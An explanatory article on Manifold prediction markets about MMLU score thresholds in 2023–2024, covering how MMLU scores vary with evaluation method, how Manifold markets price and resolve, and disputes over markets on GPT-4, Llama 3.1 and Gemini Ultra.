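# Manifold markets on MMLU score thresholds, 2023–2024

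## What MMLU measures and how a Manifold market pays out

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It covers 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Manifold is a website where anyone can post a question about the future and other users bet play money on the answer. In 2023 and 2024, some users bet on when a model would reach a given MMLU score.

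The same model can have several MMLU scores, so the outcome of a bet can depend on which one is used. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested a public version of GPT-4 and got 82.4%. A bet that GPT-4 scores above 85% wins on the first figure and loses on the second, even though both figures may be correct.

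### The exam

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built the exam, described in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), because models kept catching up with humans on earlier language tests within about a year. Students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. The test itself has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in every subject, and the rest are used as worked examples or for tuning. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

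In 2020, most models scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored close to 25%. The largest version's accuracy varied widely by subject, with 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry. The best result in the MMLU paper was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model with extra training on other question-and-answer datasets.

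Hendrycks and colleagues had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answer questions, and these non-specialists got 34.5%. The better-known figure of 89.8% for experts is an estimate. Where a subject's questions came from a real exam, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they had no such figure, they made an educated guess. They then combined the subjects into one number, so 89.8% describes an imaginary team of strong candidates, each answering in their own field, and the method is too imprecise to justify the decimal place. Elsewhere in the paper they round it to 90%, the level Google claimed for its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023.

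### From a question to a score

One high-school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23, and the answer is B, because both ends of the list count. In the original set-up, the model receives a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and then the question with its options and the word "Answer:". It then computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The scoring program takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer.

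Suppose the correct answer is B, and the model gives B a probability of 30%, A 20%, and C and D 5% each. The model earns the point, even though the remaining 40% went to words that aren't answer choices. There is no partial credit. GPT-3 once earned nothing for answering, with 97.5% confidence, that human body cells contain 23 chromosomes, when they contain 23 pairs, or 46. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the official key, even on questions where the key is wrong.

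Other scoring programs treat the same output differently. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three of them, after users of the company's public ranking of models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower there than in Meta's own paper. Under Stanford's program, HELM, the model has to produce the letter as text. If its most likely next word is "Zygote", it gets no point, whereas the original program would still have given the point as long as the right letter was more probable than the other three. The third program, a January 2023 version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and wording together. LLaMA-65B scored 63.6% with the original program, 63.7% with HELM and 48.8% with the harness. A rival model, Falcon-40B, scored several points below LLaMA-65B with the first two programs but above it with the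 harness, at 52.7%. Volunteers later rewrote the harness to match the original, but for some months two results about fifteen points apart were both called an "MMLU score".

### Settings that move a score

Even with one agreed program, the evaluator still has choices to make, such as how many solved examples to show the model. GPT-3 scored 37.7% with none and 43.9% with a few, partly because examples make it clear that the answer should be a single letter. Showing five examples, called "5-shot", became the custom.

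A model's MMLU score also depends on whether it answers at once or first writes out its reasoning, which researchers call chain of thought. In Meta's results for Llama 3.1, the largest instruction-tuned model scored 87.3% when it answered directly after five examples and 88.6% when it reasoned first with no examples. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 70.7% to 69.8%. The number of examples changed along with the reasoning, so these differences do not isolate the effect of reasoning. Google's more elaborate form of chain of thought raised Gemini Ultra's score by more than six points, from the 83.7% that Mai and Liang report for the ordinary 5-shot method.

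It also matters which stage of a model sits the exam. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, developers first train a model on a huge stock of text to predict the next word, which yields the base model, and then train it further to follow instructions. *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* has 5-shot scores for both stages at three model sizes:

| Llama 3.1 model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
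| 8B | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 70B | 79.0% | 84.0% |
| 405B | 85.4% | 87.7% |

GPT-4's 86.4% falls between the scores of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so whether Llama matched GPT-4 depends on the version. The comparison is also slightly inexact, because Meta scored the base models on the probabilities they gave each answer letter but had the tuned models write the letter out.

The last choice is arithmetic. One can divide all correct answers by all questions (the micro average), or work out a percentage for each subject and average those (the macro average). The two differ because subjects differ in size: the mean is 247 test questions, the minimum 100. Take an exam with just two subjects, law with 1,500 questions and algebra with 100, and a model that gets 70% of the law and 90% of the algebra:

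- Over questions: (1,050 + 90) ÷ 1,600 = 71.25%.
- Over subjects: (70% + 90%) ÷ 2 = 80%.

With 57 subjects, the gap between the two averages shrinks. The tuned Llama 3.1 405B scores 87.7% averaged over questions and 87.3% averaged over subjects, so the outcome of a bet with a threshold of 87.5% would depend on which average was used. Evaluators don't all use the same one. The original paper reports a weighted average, Meta reports the average over subjects unless it states otherwise, and in *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023) a maintainer of the Hugging Face ranking confirms that the ranking also shows the plain average of subject scores.

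### GPT-4's 86.4%

OpenAI's March 2023 score for GPT-4 became the reference point for later bets. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%, both 5-shot. The best earlier result that OpenAI listed was 75.2%, from Google's Flan-PaLM, eleven points below GPT-4. GPT-4 answered the MMLU questions by picking the letter directly, without the chain of thought that OpenAI used for a school mathematics test in the same table.

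GPT-4's score of 86.4% on a test of 14,079 questions is about 12,160 right answers, and a tenth of a point is about 14 questions. Treating the questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones gives a standard error of √(0.864 × 0.136 ÷ 14,079), or about 0.3 points. A rival's score of 86.5% would therefore be higher than GPT-4's but wouldn't give much reason to think the rival was the better model.

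OpenAI's figure is for the base model, and Mai and Liang point out that OpenAI used an internal version that outsiders could not examine. Mai and Liang got their own 82.4% from the version labelled 0613, using standard prompts. OpenAI found that its base and tuned models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice parts of human exams, so tuning may not explain the four-point gap, but the difference in prompts or versions could.

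Mai and Liang retested 25 models on MMLU. The eight available only through a company's own service, including GPT-4, all scored 1.4 to 5.0 points below the company's figure. Of the 17 with downloadable weights, only one was off by more than two points. This pattern is only suggestive, because Mai and Liang had to alter their prompts for the Claude models, which make up five of the eight. Still, a bettor using a company's figure to predict an independent test result had reason to subtract a few points.

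### Shares, prices and mana

Manifold's play money is called mana (Ṁ). New users get some free (Ṁ500 in an early version of Manifold's FAQ, Ṁ1,000 in a later one) and cannot turn it into cash. In a yes/no market, they spend it on YES or NO shares. When the market ends, each winning share pays Ṁ1 and each losing share pays nothing.

A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing if it resolves NO, so its price can be read as a probability. Suppose YES shares in a market on some MMLU threshold cost Ṁ0.75. A trader who buys 300 at that price spends Ṁ225, and either collects Ṁ300 for a profit of Ṁ75 or loses the Ṁ225. If the true chance is 75%, the bet breaks even on average. A trader who puts the chance at 85% expects to collect 0.85 × 300 = Ṁ255, a gain of Ṁ30, so they have a reason to buy. Buying raises the price until nobody with mana to spare thinks YES is underpriced.

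In practice 300 shares would cost more than Ṁ225, because the price rises during the purchase. Traders mostly deal with an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of YES and NO shares. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* describes its rule for yes/no markets created after 15 March 2022. For a market that opens at 50%, the rule amounts to keeping the product of the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool constant, and setting the price of YES to the number of NO shares divided by the total.

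A pool funded with the Ṁ50 that a creator once put in by default starts with 50 YES and 50 NO shares. If a trader bets Ṁ50 on YES, the market maker converts the money into 50 new shares of each kind, bringing the pool to 100 of each. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product of the two share counts is back at 2,500. The trader receives 75 YES shares, leaving 25 YES and 100 NO in the pool, and the price rises from 50% to 80%. In a pool of 1,000 of each, the same bet buys about 98 shares and moves the price to about 52%.

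When a market has few traders and a small pool, its price may reflect only one person's opinion, and that opinion may be out of date. In *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a Manifold employee found 16% surprisingly high for a market on whether credible experts would call GPT-4 sentient, and noted that the market was new and needed more traders. Limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a fixed price, help steady prices, as does the extra mana that Manifold adds to busier markets.

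### Who decides the outcome

The person who writes a question normally also resolves it by declaring the answer, which triggers the payout. Manifold's founders admitted in their launch post that a creator might cheat, or that traders might disagree with the decision and have no recourse. Manifold has since added moderators. Under its rules, they may correct a resolution that everyone agrees is wrong by the market's own criteria, but the creator's reading stands if it is defensible, "even if poorly".

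If a market's description names a score threshold but doesn't specify how many examples the prompt includes, whether the model may use chain of thought, or who must run the test, the creator can defensibly choose either a company's figure or an independent one. Creators can also hold shares in their own markets. A creator who profits from an ambiguous decision gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is obvious.

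Instead of YES or NO, a market can resolve N/A, which cancels it. Traders get their mana back, and those who had already sold shares at a profit lose that profit. Early on, creators could choose N/A themselves, but under the later version of Manifold's FAQ, only moderators and staff can. If a creator has vanished and the criteria are unclear, three moderators may resolve the market if they all agree on one reading. Otherwise, they cancel it.

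### How accurate the prices are

*Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, by Metaculus employee Nikos Bosse, compares the two forecasting sites on 64 yes/no questions that ran on both. Metaculus has no shares or prices; its users state probabilities and the site combines them. Bosse computed Brier scores, the squared gap between forecast and outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the life of each question. A perfect score is 0, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus averaged 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, with Metaculus ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. A forecaster who always gave the true outcome a 71% probability would score about 0.084, and one who always gave it 67% would score about 0.107.

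The gap is real on those questions but hard to generalise. The questions had all started on Metaculus, and many concerned the war in Ukraine. Metaculus also had far more forecasters on them, so Bosse could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the larger crowd.

*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis of past Manifold markets, found that prices leaned towards YES by around 8 percentage points early in a market's life, around 6 at the midpoint and around 1 as resolution approached. This may be especially relevant to bets on whether a model will reach a given score by a given date. Heavier trading did not clearly make the prices more accurate.

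## Markets on matching GPT-4's 86.4%

### What forecasters expected before GPT-4

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began commissioning forecasts of MMLU scores in 2021. His first forecasters, on the platform Hypermind, expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 57%. By then DeepMind's Chinchilla had reached 67.5%. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for 30 June 2023.

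Steinhardt started from two existing models. Minerva, which Google had trained further on scientific and mathematical text, scored about 75% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, against 54.9% for Chinchilla. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the other 38 would score (75 − 54.9) × 19 ÷ 57 = 6.7 points higher than Chinchilla overall, for a total of 74.2%. Known improvements that nobody had yet applied seemed worth about five more points, which gave 79%. His other estimate used the trend in scores, which had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. A year at three quarters of that pace would add 10.8 points, which gave 85%. He leaned towards a median of 83%, then lowered it slightly because he saw an 18% chance that nobody would publish a better general-purpose model in time.

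GPT-4's 86.4% fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had put the chance of a score at least that high at about one in three. The Metaculus crowd's forecast from the same day was similar but slightly more optimistic, and so slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did badly again. Their median that July was 72.5%, lower than the score Steinhardt thought researchers could get by combining Minerva and Chinchilla. GPT-4's score was also far outside the range these forecasters had settled on by mid-August.

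A forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022 is harder to score because it asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with those on Metaculus in August 2023, which had a median of 90.2%. The tournament's superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, had given a 5% chance to a score above about 90%, while Metaculus users gave it a 50% chance. The tournament's AI experts looked somewhat better, as Metaculus users saw a 30% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile. This compares one forecast with another, though, and the Metaculus users had the advantage of knowing GPT-4's score.

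All these forecasts were about the highest score credibly claimed for any AI system, so OpenAI's own report was enough to settle the 2023 question. 86.4% then became the score for other developers to match.

### An open model at 86.4%

In June 2023, models that anyone could download scored far below GPT-4 on MMLU. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, from the research group LMSYS, listed GPT-4 at 86.4%, Guanaco-65B at 62.1% and LMSYS's own Vicuna-33B at 59.2%.

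The Manifold user oldmacdonald created a market titled *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* To resolve YES, an open-source language model had to score at least 86.4% on the MMLU average. The description didn't specify how many solved examples the model could be given, whether it could reason before answering, or who had to run the test.

Traders were more interested in what "open-source" meant. One asked about a model that hackers had stolen and put on a file-sharing network, and about a company that released its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for research only. The user oldmacdonald replied that both would count, since the only test was whether people outside the organisation could get the weights. Programmers usually use the term more strictly, but the bet was about the risk of misuse, and a stolen model can be misused as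 easily as a licensed one. The reply appears to carry Manifold's "predicts YES" label, which marks a commenter who holds YES shares. If so, oldmacdonald stood to gain from the broad definition, although the reason given is sensible.

Another trader pointed out that a model had "technically" passed GPT-4 already, through contamination, and asked whether such a model would count. The trader was referring to an experiment in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023). Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of text that also occur in the test. To evade that search, Yang and colleagues had a strong language model, such as GPT-4, reword each MMLU question until a program found no overlap with the original.

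They then trained Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model, on the reworded test for 16 passes, and its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. When they reworded only the questions, not the answer options, it reached 89.9%, and the even smaller 7B model reached 88.5%. The 13B model trained on a Chinese translation of the questions scored 93.7% on the English test. The original models saw five examples before each question and the retrained ones saw none, but the effect of that difference is far too small to explain a thirty-point jump.

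The trader was therefore right, but only about the versions with the original answer options. The better-known score of 85.9% is half a point below the threshold. The experiment also didn't measure how much contamination raises scores in ordinary training, where a given test question might appear once or twice among trillions of words. It does show that a model with a high score can pass an overlap check and still have seen the test.

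That became a practical problem on 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. The instruction-tuned version scored 87.3% with five examples, and anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download it. Meta had looked for test questions in its training data by searching for shared runs of eight tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this search flagged so many MMLU questions that too few clean ones remained for a useful comparison, so Meta could not estimate how much contamination had helped. Llama would have failed if oldmacdonald had required a model with no evidence of contamination, and nobody could have applied a rule that excluded a model only when contamination explained its score.

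The surviving copy of the market dates from before the market closed and doesn't show a price, the number of traders, an answer to the contamination question or a resolution. Llama's 87.3% meets the written criteria for YES. A similar Metaculus question with no MMLU threshold, *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable as the original GPT-4 be available for download before 2025?* (2023), resolved Yes.

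oldmacdonald named a test and a score, which at least gave traders something to check. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a win on "at least X standardized major benchmarks", and its creator promised to specify X later. That market attracted 73 traders and Ṁ24,000 of bets, and resolved N/A.

### Meta against GPT-4's average

A user called tk set a broader test, also with a deadline at the end of 2024, in Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*. Meta's model had to beat GPT-4's average over three benchmarks. tk listed GPT-4's scores as 95.3% on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, 86.4% on MMLU, and 96.3% on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. The HellaSwag and MMLU scores were marked "few-shot", meaning the model was given a few solved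 examples. The market was small, with 22 traders and about Ṁ1,000 of bets.

On 3 January 2025 tk resolved the market YES based on Llama 3.1 405B, citing scores of 88.6% on MMLU and 96.9% on ARC. Meta had published no HellaSwag score for the model, and tk had found no reliable one elsewhere. The MMLU score also wasn't few-shot, as the model had seen no examples, and it had reasoned before answering.

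The missing score matters because the criterion was an average. GPT-4's three scores add up to 278.0 points (2.780 in the decimals that tk used). Llama's two add up to 185.5, so it needed more than 278.0 − 185.5 = 92.5% on HellaSwag. That could be almost three points worse than GPT-4, which makes YES a reasonable guess. The target rises, however, with other Llama scores from the same Meta paper:

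| Llama 3.1 405B | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, reasoning first, no examples | 88.6% | 96.9% | above 92.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, five examples | 87.3% | 96.9% | above 93.8% |
| Base model | 85.2% | 96.1% | above 96.7% |

The middle row fits tk's "few-shot" label for MMLU, and in it Llama could trail GPT-4 slightly on HellaSwag and still win. The bottom row compares base models, since OpenAI's 86.4% is for GPT-4's base model. In that row Llama is behind on both known tests and would have to beat GPT-4 by more than 1.4 points on HellaSwag to win.

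Even a published HellaSwag score would have been hard to interpret. Meta flagged 85% of that test as contaminated and estimated how much this helped the model by comparing its score on the whole test with its score on the clean part. The difference was 14.3 points for the 405B model, so a score of 93% on the whole test, for example, would have meant about 79% on the clean questions. tk suspected that nobody had reported a score because of contamination.

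To fill the gap, tk pointed to Llama's higher rating on Chatbot Arena. That is evidence that Llama was the better chatbot, which is the question in the market's title, but under the description the market was to be settled by an average of three test scores. Other evidence also favours Llama overall. In Meta's paper, Llama beats a later version of GPT-4, labelled 0125, on MMLU by 2.2 points with five examples and by 3.2 with reasoning. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, a page in its model rankings, places the model second of 67 tracked at its release, though it had dropped to 169th of 248 by June 2026. A strict creator could have asked moderators to cancel the market, but YES was defensible, which is enough under Manifold's rules.

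Commenters on the market were more concerned about the licence than about the missing score. One trader objected that Llama was "not open source, just open weights", meaning that people could download the model but lacked other things open-source software normally provides. The reply was that authoritative sources disagreed, and tk counted it as open source. oldmacdonald had avoided this argument by defining the term while the market was running.

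Some Metaculus users were forecasting a narrower event in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4*, which concerned when a Chinese developer would beat GPT-4's few-shot MMLU score. Because that question specifies "few-shot", a score like the 88.6% that tk used would be easier to challenge. On 23 December 2024, the question was still open, but the median forecast of its 62 participants was 10 December 2024. They evidently thought it more likely than not that a Chinese developer had already beaten the score.

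### Half a point for base models only

The user ampdot created a Manifold market on whether Meta would improve on its own scores, *Will Meta release any same-size LLaMa that performs better at MMLU*, with a deadline of 14 October 2024. To count, a new model had to be within 10% of the size of a Llama 3.1 model and score at least half a point higher than that model. Only base models qualified. The rules excluded further training to follow instructions and continued training on synthetic data, which is text written by other models.

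The description gives two scores for Llama 3.1 405B: 85.2% for the base model, which is 1.2 points below GPT-4's 86.4%, and 88.7% for the instruction-tuned model, which is 2.3 points above it. Meta's paper gives the same base score but lists 88.6% for the tuned model when it reasons before answering. Without that reasoning, the tuned model still gets 87.3%, so tuning alone is enough to raise Llama's score above GPT-4's. The gap between the base and tuned models is also much larger than sampling error.

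In the worked example, however, ampdot confused base and tuned models. ampdot gave Llama 3.1 70B a score of 83.6% and said a successor would need 84.1%, but Meta's paper lists 83.6% for the tuned model and 79.3% for the base model. The market's rules required comparing base models, so the threshold should have been 79.8%. A new base model scoring 82% would have resolved the market YES under the rules but NO under the example. ampdot also described 83.6% as an improvement on Llama 3.0 70B's 79.5%. If 79.5% is a base score, as it probably is given how close it is to 79.3%, Llama 3.1 brought no improvement at this size, and a half-point gain was harder to achieve than it looked.

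By 20 September 2024 the market had 38 traders and Ṁ22,000 of play-money bets, and its price was 70%. The price had been much higher, and one trader mentioned buying at 99% and slowly selling the position. Another had a limit order to spend Ṁ1,000 on NO at 75%, and someone else had added Ṁ3,000 to the pool.

Five days later Meta released Llama 3.2 in four sizes: text-only models of 1B and 3B, and models of 11B and 90B that could also interpret images (Willison 2024, *Llama 3.2*). None of them is within 10% of 8B, 70B or 405B. The two larger models wouldn't have helped YES under a looser size rule either. IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* explains that Meta added the image features without changing the underlying language model. Roucher, in *Llama 3-2 release*, concluded from this that the 90B model's text scores should match those of the 70B.

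The 20 September copy is too early to show ampdot's decision, but the market should have resolved NO because there was no qualifying release before the deadline. On 20 September, a NO share cost about Ṁ0.30 and would have paid Ṁ1. YES might have lost even with a longer deadline. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, but only in a tuned version. When the user migtissera asked for the base model in *Will you be releasing the base model?*, Meta's Llama team replied that it was still the same as 3.1.

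## How Gemini Ultra reached 90% and what it settled

On 6 December 2023, Google announced Gemini, a family of models in three sizes, and reported an MMLU score of 90.04% for the largest, Gemini Ultra. That beat GPT-4's 86.4% and slightly exceeded 89.8%, the rough estimate for human experts. With the ordinary 5-shot method, however, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. The claims that Gemini Ultra had passed 90% and that it had passed GPT-4 therefore both depended on accepting Google's new way of taking the test.

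### Thirty-two attempts and a cut-off

Google calls its method "uncertainty-routed chain of thought" and describes it in its technical report, *Gemini* (2023). For each question:

1. The model reasons its way to an answer 32 separate times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program finds the most common of the 32 answers.
3. If that answer's share of the 32 is above a cut-off, it becomes the final answer.
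4. If not, the program ignores all 32 and uses the greedy answer, which the model gives without writing out any reasoning, always taking the most likely next word.

Google picked the cut-off separately for each model, using validation questions, which are MMLU questions outside the test itself.

Suppose the cut-off is 60%, and the question is what an £80 coat costs after a 25% price rise followed by a 20% cut. The options are (A) £76, (B) £80, (C) £84 and (D) £100. The greedy answer is C, because the model has added the percentages to get a 5% rise. When it works through the steps, it gets £100 and then £80 in 26 of the 32 attempts, which end at B. That is 81%, which is above the cut-off, so the final answer is B, which is correct.

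Now suppose the question is when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War, with the options (A) 1618, (B) 1648, (C) 1658 and (D) 1713. The greedy answer is B, which is right. The model's written reasoning often gives the start of the war instead of its end, and the attempts split 14 for A, 12 for B, 4 for C and 2 for D. A plain vote would choose A, which is wrong. But A has only 44% of the attempts, so the program uses the greedy answer instead and gets the question right.

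### Two models, four methods

Google also ran GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service in November 2023. The launch version of *Gemini* gives both models' results with the routed method, a plain vote of 32 attempts (plain CoT@32), and greedy answers alone. The 5-shot figure for GPT-4 comes from OpenAI.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader | Who passes 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 points | Neither |
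| Greedy answer, run by Google | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 | Neither |
| Plain CoT@32 | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 | Neither |
| Routed CoT@32 | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra by 2.75 | Gemini Ultra |

Gemini Ultra leads in only one row, and it is also the only row in which anyone reaches 90%.

The routed method scored 90% by choosing, for each question, between the plain vote's answer and the greedy answer, which score 85% and 84% on their own. It differs from the vote only on questions below the cut-off, where it uses the greedy answer. Because it scored five points higher than the vote, the greedy answer must have been right about 700 more times on those questions (5% of 14,079). Above the cut-off it uses the vote, which must have been right about 850 more times than the greedy answer (6%). Written reasoning therefore helped Gemini Ultra a lot when its attempts agreed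 and hurt it nearly as much when they didn't, and in a plain vote the two effects almost cancel out.

GPT-4 gained about three points from the vote and nothing more from the routing. Either its greedy answers were no better than the vote on the questions below its cut-off, or its cut-off was so low that few questions fell below it. Google's appendix doesn't give the cut-offs or a reason why the routing helped only Gemini Ultra. The effect there was large. If a fifth of the questions fell below the cut-off, the greedy answer would have beaten the vote by 25 percentage points on them.

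Gemini Ultra's score of 90.04% is only 0.04 points above 90%. If the score is an average over questions, that margin is about six questions, and the standard error is about 0.25 points. A second run with fresh random attempts could easily have come out at 89.9%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, on his Substack thezvi, quoted Google's "above 90%" next to the actual 90.04% and added sarcastically, "what a coincidence, that is not suspicious at all". A team that wanted to announce 90% had an obvious reason to keep refining its method until it got there, but we can't tell from the score alone whether Google did so.

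### The dispute over the comparison

Mai and Liang objected to a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra's routed score with GPT-4's 5-shot score. They called the comparison uncontrolled because the routed method had raised Gemini's score so much. The main text of the technical report has the same problem because it gives 86.4% as the previous best result right after announcing 90.04%.

In Google's defence, the same report lists GPT-4's 87.29% in a table and the results in which Gemini Ultra loses in the appendix. Critics could make their case because Google had published these numbers. Google also tuned a separate cut-off for GPT-4, and did the tuning on questions outside the test. Using the mismatched figures exaggerated Gemini's lead by less than a percentage point, from 2.75 to 3.64 points.

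The choice of method matters more than the mismatch. Google invented the routed method for its Gemini report, and it is the only one of the four methods that puts Gemini ahead. It fairly tests how much a model can do with a lot of extra computation, here some 450,000 reasoned answers for one exam. But a chatbot user normally gets one answer per question, and on that basis GPT-4 was about level with Gemini or ahead of it.

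The 5-shot scores aren't directly comparable either, because each company tested its own model. When Google ran both models with greedy decoding, GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.2 points, too little to matter. Google had a motive not to get the best score from GPT-4, but Mai and Liang had no such motive and got an even lower score for it.

Nobody outside Google could check Gemini Ultra's score in December 2023. The public could use only the mid-sized Gemini Pro, through Google's chatbot Bard, and Google promised in a footnote to its report that it would give more details before Ultra became generally available. Outsiders also had to trust Google's statement that it had removed test questions from the training data. Google itself described how easily a score can change. After a hundred extra training steps on certain website extracts, Gemini Ultra scored 96.0% on HellaSwag with one solved example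 in the prompt. Its reported score was 87.8%, with ten examples.

### Microsoft's 90.10%

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, responded the following week, according to MSPowerUser's *Microsoft proves that GPT-4 can beat Google Gemini Ultra*. Its researchers had already developed Medprompt, a combination of prompting techniques for medical questions that asks the model several times and merges the answers. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* describes how they adapted it to MMLU. Medprompt scored 89.1% with five calls to GPT-4 per question and 89.56% with twenty. The researchers then added a set of simpler prompts and a procedure for choosing between the two kinds of answer, based partly on GPT-4's confidence in each. This version, Medprompt+, scored 90.10%.

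That is 0.06 points more than Gemini Ultra, or about eight questions, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was better. Microsoft also kept extending its method after seeing how earlier versions scored on MMLU, which makes the last half point especially weak evidence. The reply does show that GPT-4 could also reach 90% once a motivated team had worked on the prompts for what Microsoft described as a couple of days.

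It is harder to say how much the prompts added. Microsoft's chart gives a 5-shot score of 86.4% for the GPT-4 version it used, labelled 1106. OpenAI had published the same figure in March for an earlier version, so Microsoft may have copied it instead of measuring a new baseline. Microsoft released scripts, but outsiders couldn't fully repeat the experiment because Medprompt+ needed confidence scores that OpenAI's public service did not yet provide.

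Microsoft also reported that GPT-4 beat Gemini Ultra on six other tests, mostly with simple prompts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Google had reported Gemini Ultra ahead by 53.2% to 52.9%, but Microsoft got 68.42% from GPT-4 without showing it any solved examples. McKay noted in *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques to Push the Boundaries* that GPT-4 had now outscored a model that Google didn't plan to launch until the next year.

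### Scores from outside the companies

Mai and Liang's 2024 retests included Gemini Pro but not Gemini Ultra. Pro scored 70.0%, compared with Google's 5-shot figure of 71.8%. Mai and Liang also cite an earlier outside test by Akter and colleagues, in which Pro scored 65.22%. Google had reported 79.13% for Pro using the routed method and eight attempts per question, so a reader who saw only that figure would have expected a much higher score on an ordinary test than Pro achieved.

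Five months after Google's announcement, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the 25 models in this independent comparison, at 84.6%, more than five points below 90%.

A bet that said only "90% on MMLU" could defensibly have resolved YES on 6 December. Requiring five examples and a direct answer, a publicly available model, or an independent test would have ruled that out, as would a rule against departures from the original test, like the one the forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu included in their own bet.

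### Gemini against GPT-4 on Manifold

The Manifold markets described here were about whether Gemini would beat GPT-4, and none used a 90% threshold. Traders had mostly expected Gemini to win. After the launch, the probability in one of these markets fell from about 80% to about 60%, even though Google had just claimed record results on 30 of 32 benchmarks.

The user hyperion created a market called *Will Google Gemini perform better (text) than GPT-4?* Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists it with 46 traders and about Ṁ6,000 of bets. The rules called for results on a wide range of tests, such as MMLU. Parts of the rules seem to come from an earlier hyperion market about whether anyone would build a model comparable to GPT-4, because they define "comparable" as equal or extremely close. The title uses the word "better" instead, so a near-tie could count as YES under the rules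 but NO under the title.

hyperion promised to resolve the market as soon as accurate evaluations of Gemini were available. The comparison would be with the GPT-4 that OpenAI was offering through its programming interface (API) in the same month, and a GPT-4.5 would not count. If Google released Gemini only as a chatbot and all the benchmarks were internal to Google, the market would resolve N/A.

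The launch came close to meeting that N/A condition, since the public could use only Bard and the scores for Ultra were Google's own. But the rules gave outside evaluators until the end of 2024 to get access, so it made sense to wait. Google's figures would have supported a YES resolution. In its main table of text results, Gemini Ultra beats GPT-4 on eight of nine tests, or seven if one uses the 5-shot scores for MMLU. A week later, Microsoft published a table in which GPT-4 led on all seven tests covered.

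Mai and Liang's 2024 comparison was the kind of outside evaluation hyperion had asked for, at least on MMLU. GPT-4 beat Gemini Pro by 82.4% to 70.0%. The rules didn't specify which size of Gemini counted. The result favours NO if "Gemini" means Pro, but it is only one test and excludes Ultra.

hyperion eventually resolved the market YES, based on a comparison of Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 with GPT-4o and citing benchmarks on Google's developer blog. These were newer models than the ones available at Gemini's launch. GPT-4o is a reasonable choice under the same-month rule if it counts as a version of GPT-4 and the relevant evaluation is the one for Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. The trouble is that the rules called for a decision as soon as accurate evaluations existed, and by waiting for a later Gemini, hyperion gave Google more time to catch up.

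The resolution is stamped "2025-02-01", which probably means 1 February. A stamp of "2025-02-14" in Manifold's *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* shows that the site put the month before the day by mid-February. The resolution could still date from 2 January, which would fit better with the end-of-2024 deadline.

One commenter argued that the first accurate evaluation was closer to the December 2023 launch, but that the answer would have been the same. The commenter took this back in a follow-up, writing, "I remember there being a lot of arguments about CoT@32 vs 5-shot." The commenter had no stake in the market but thought the dispute made the resolution debatable. It was, but MMLU was a small part of the reason, because on Google's figures Gemini Ultra wins most of the tests with either MMLU method. The harder choices were whether to trust those figures,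 which Gemini to test and when to test it. Accrue shows 55% beside the market, apparently the last price before it resolved, so traders were unsure how hyperion would resolve it.

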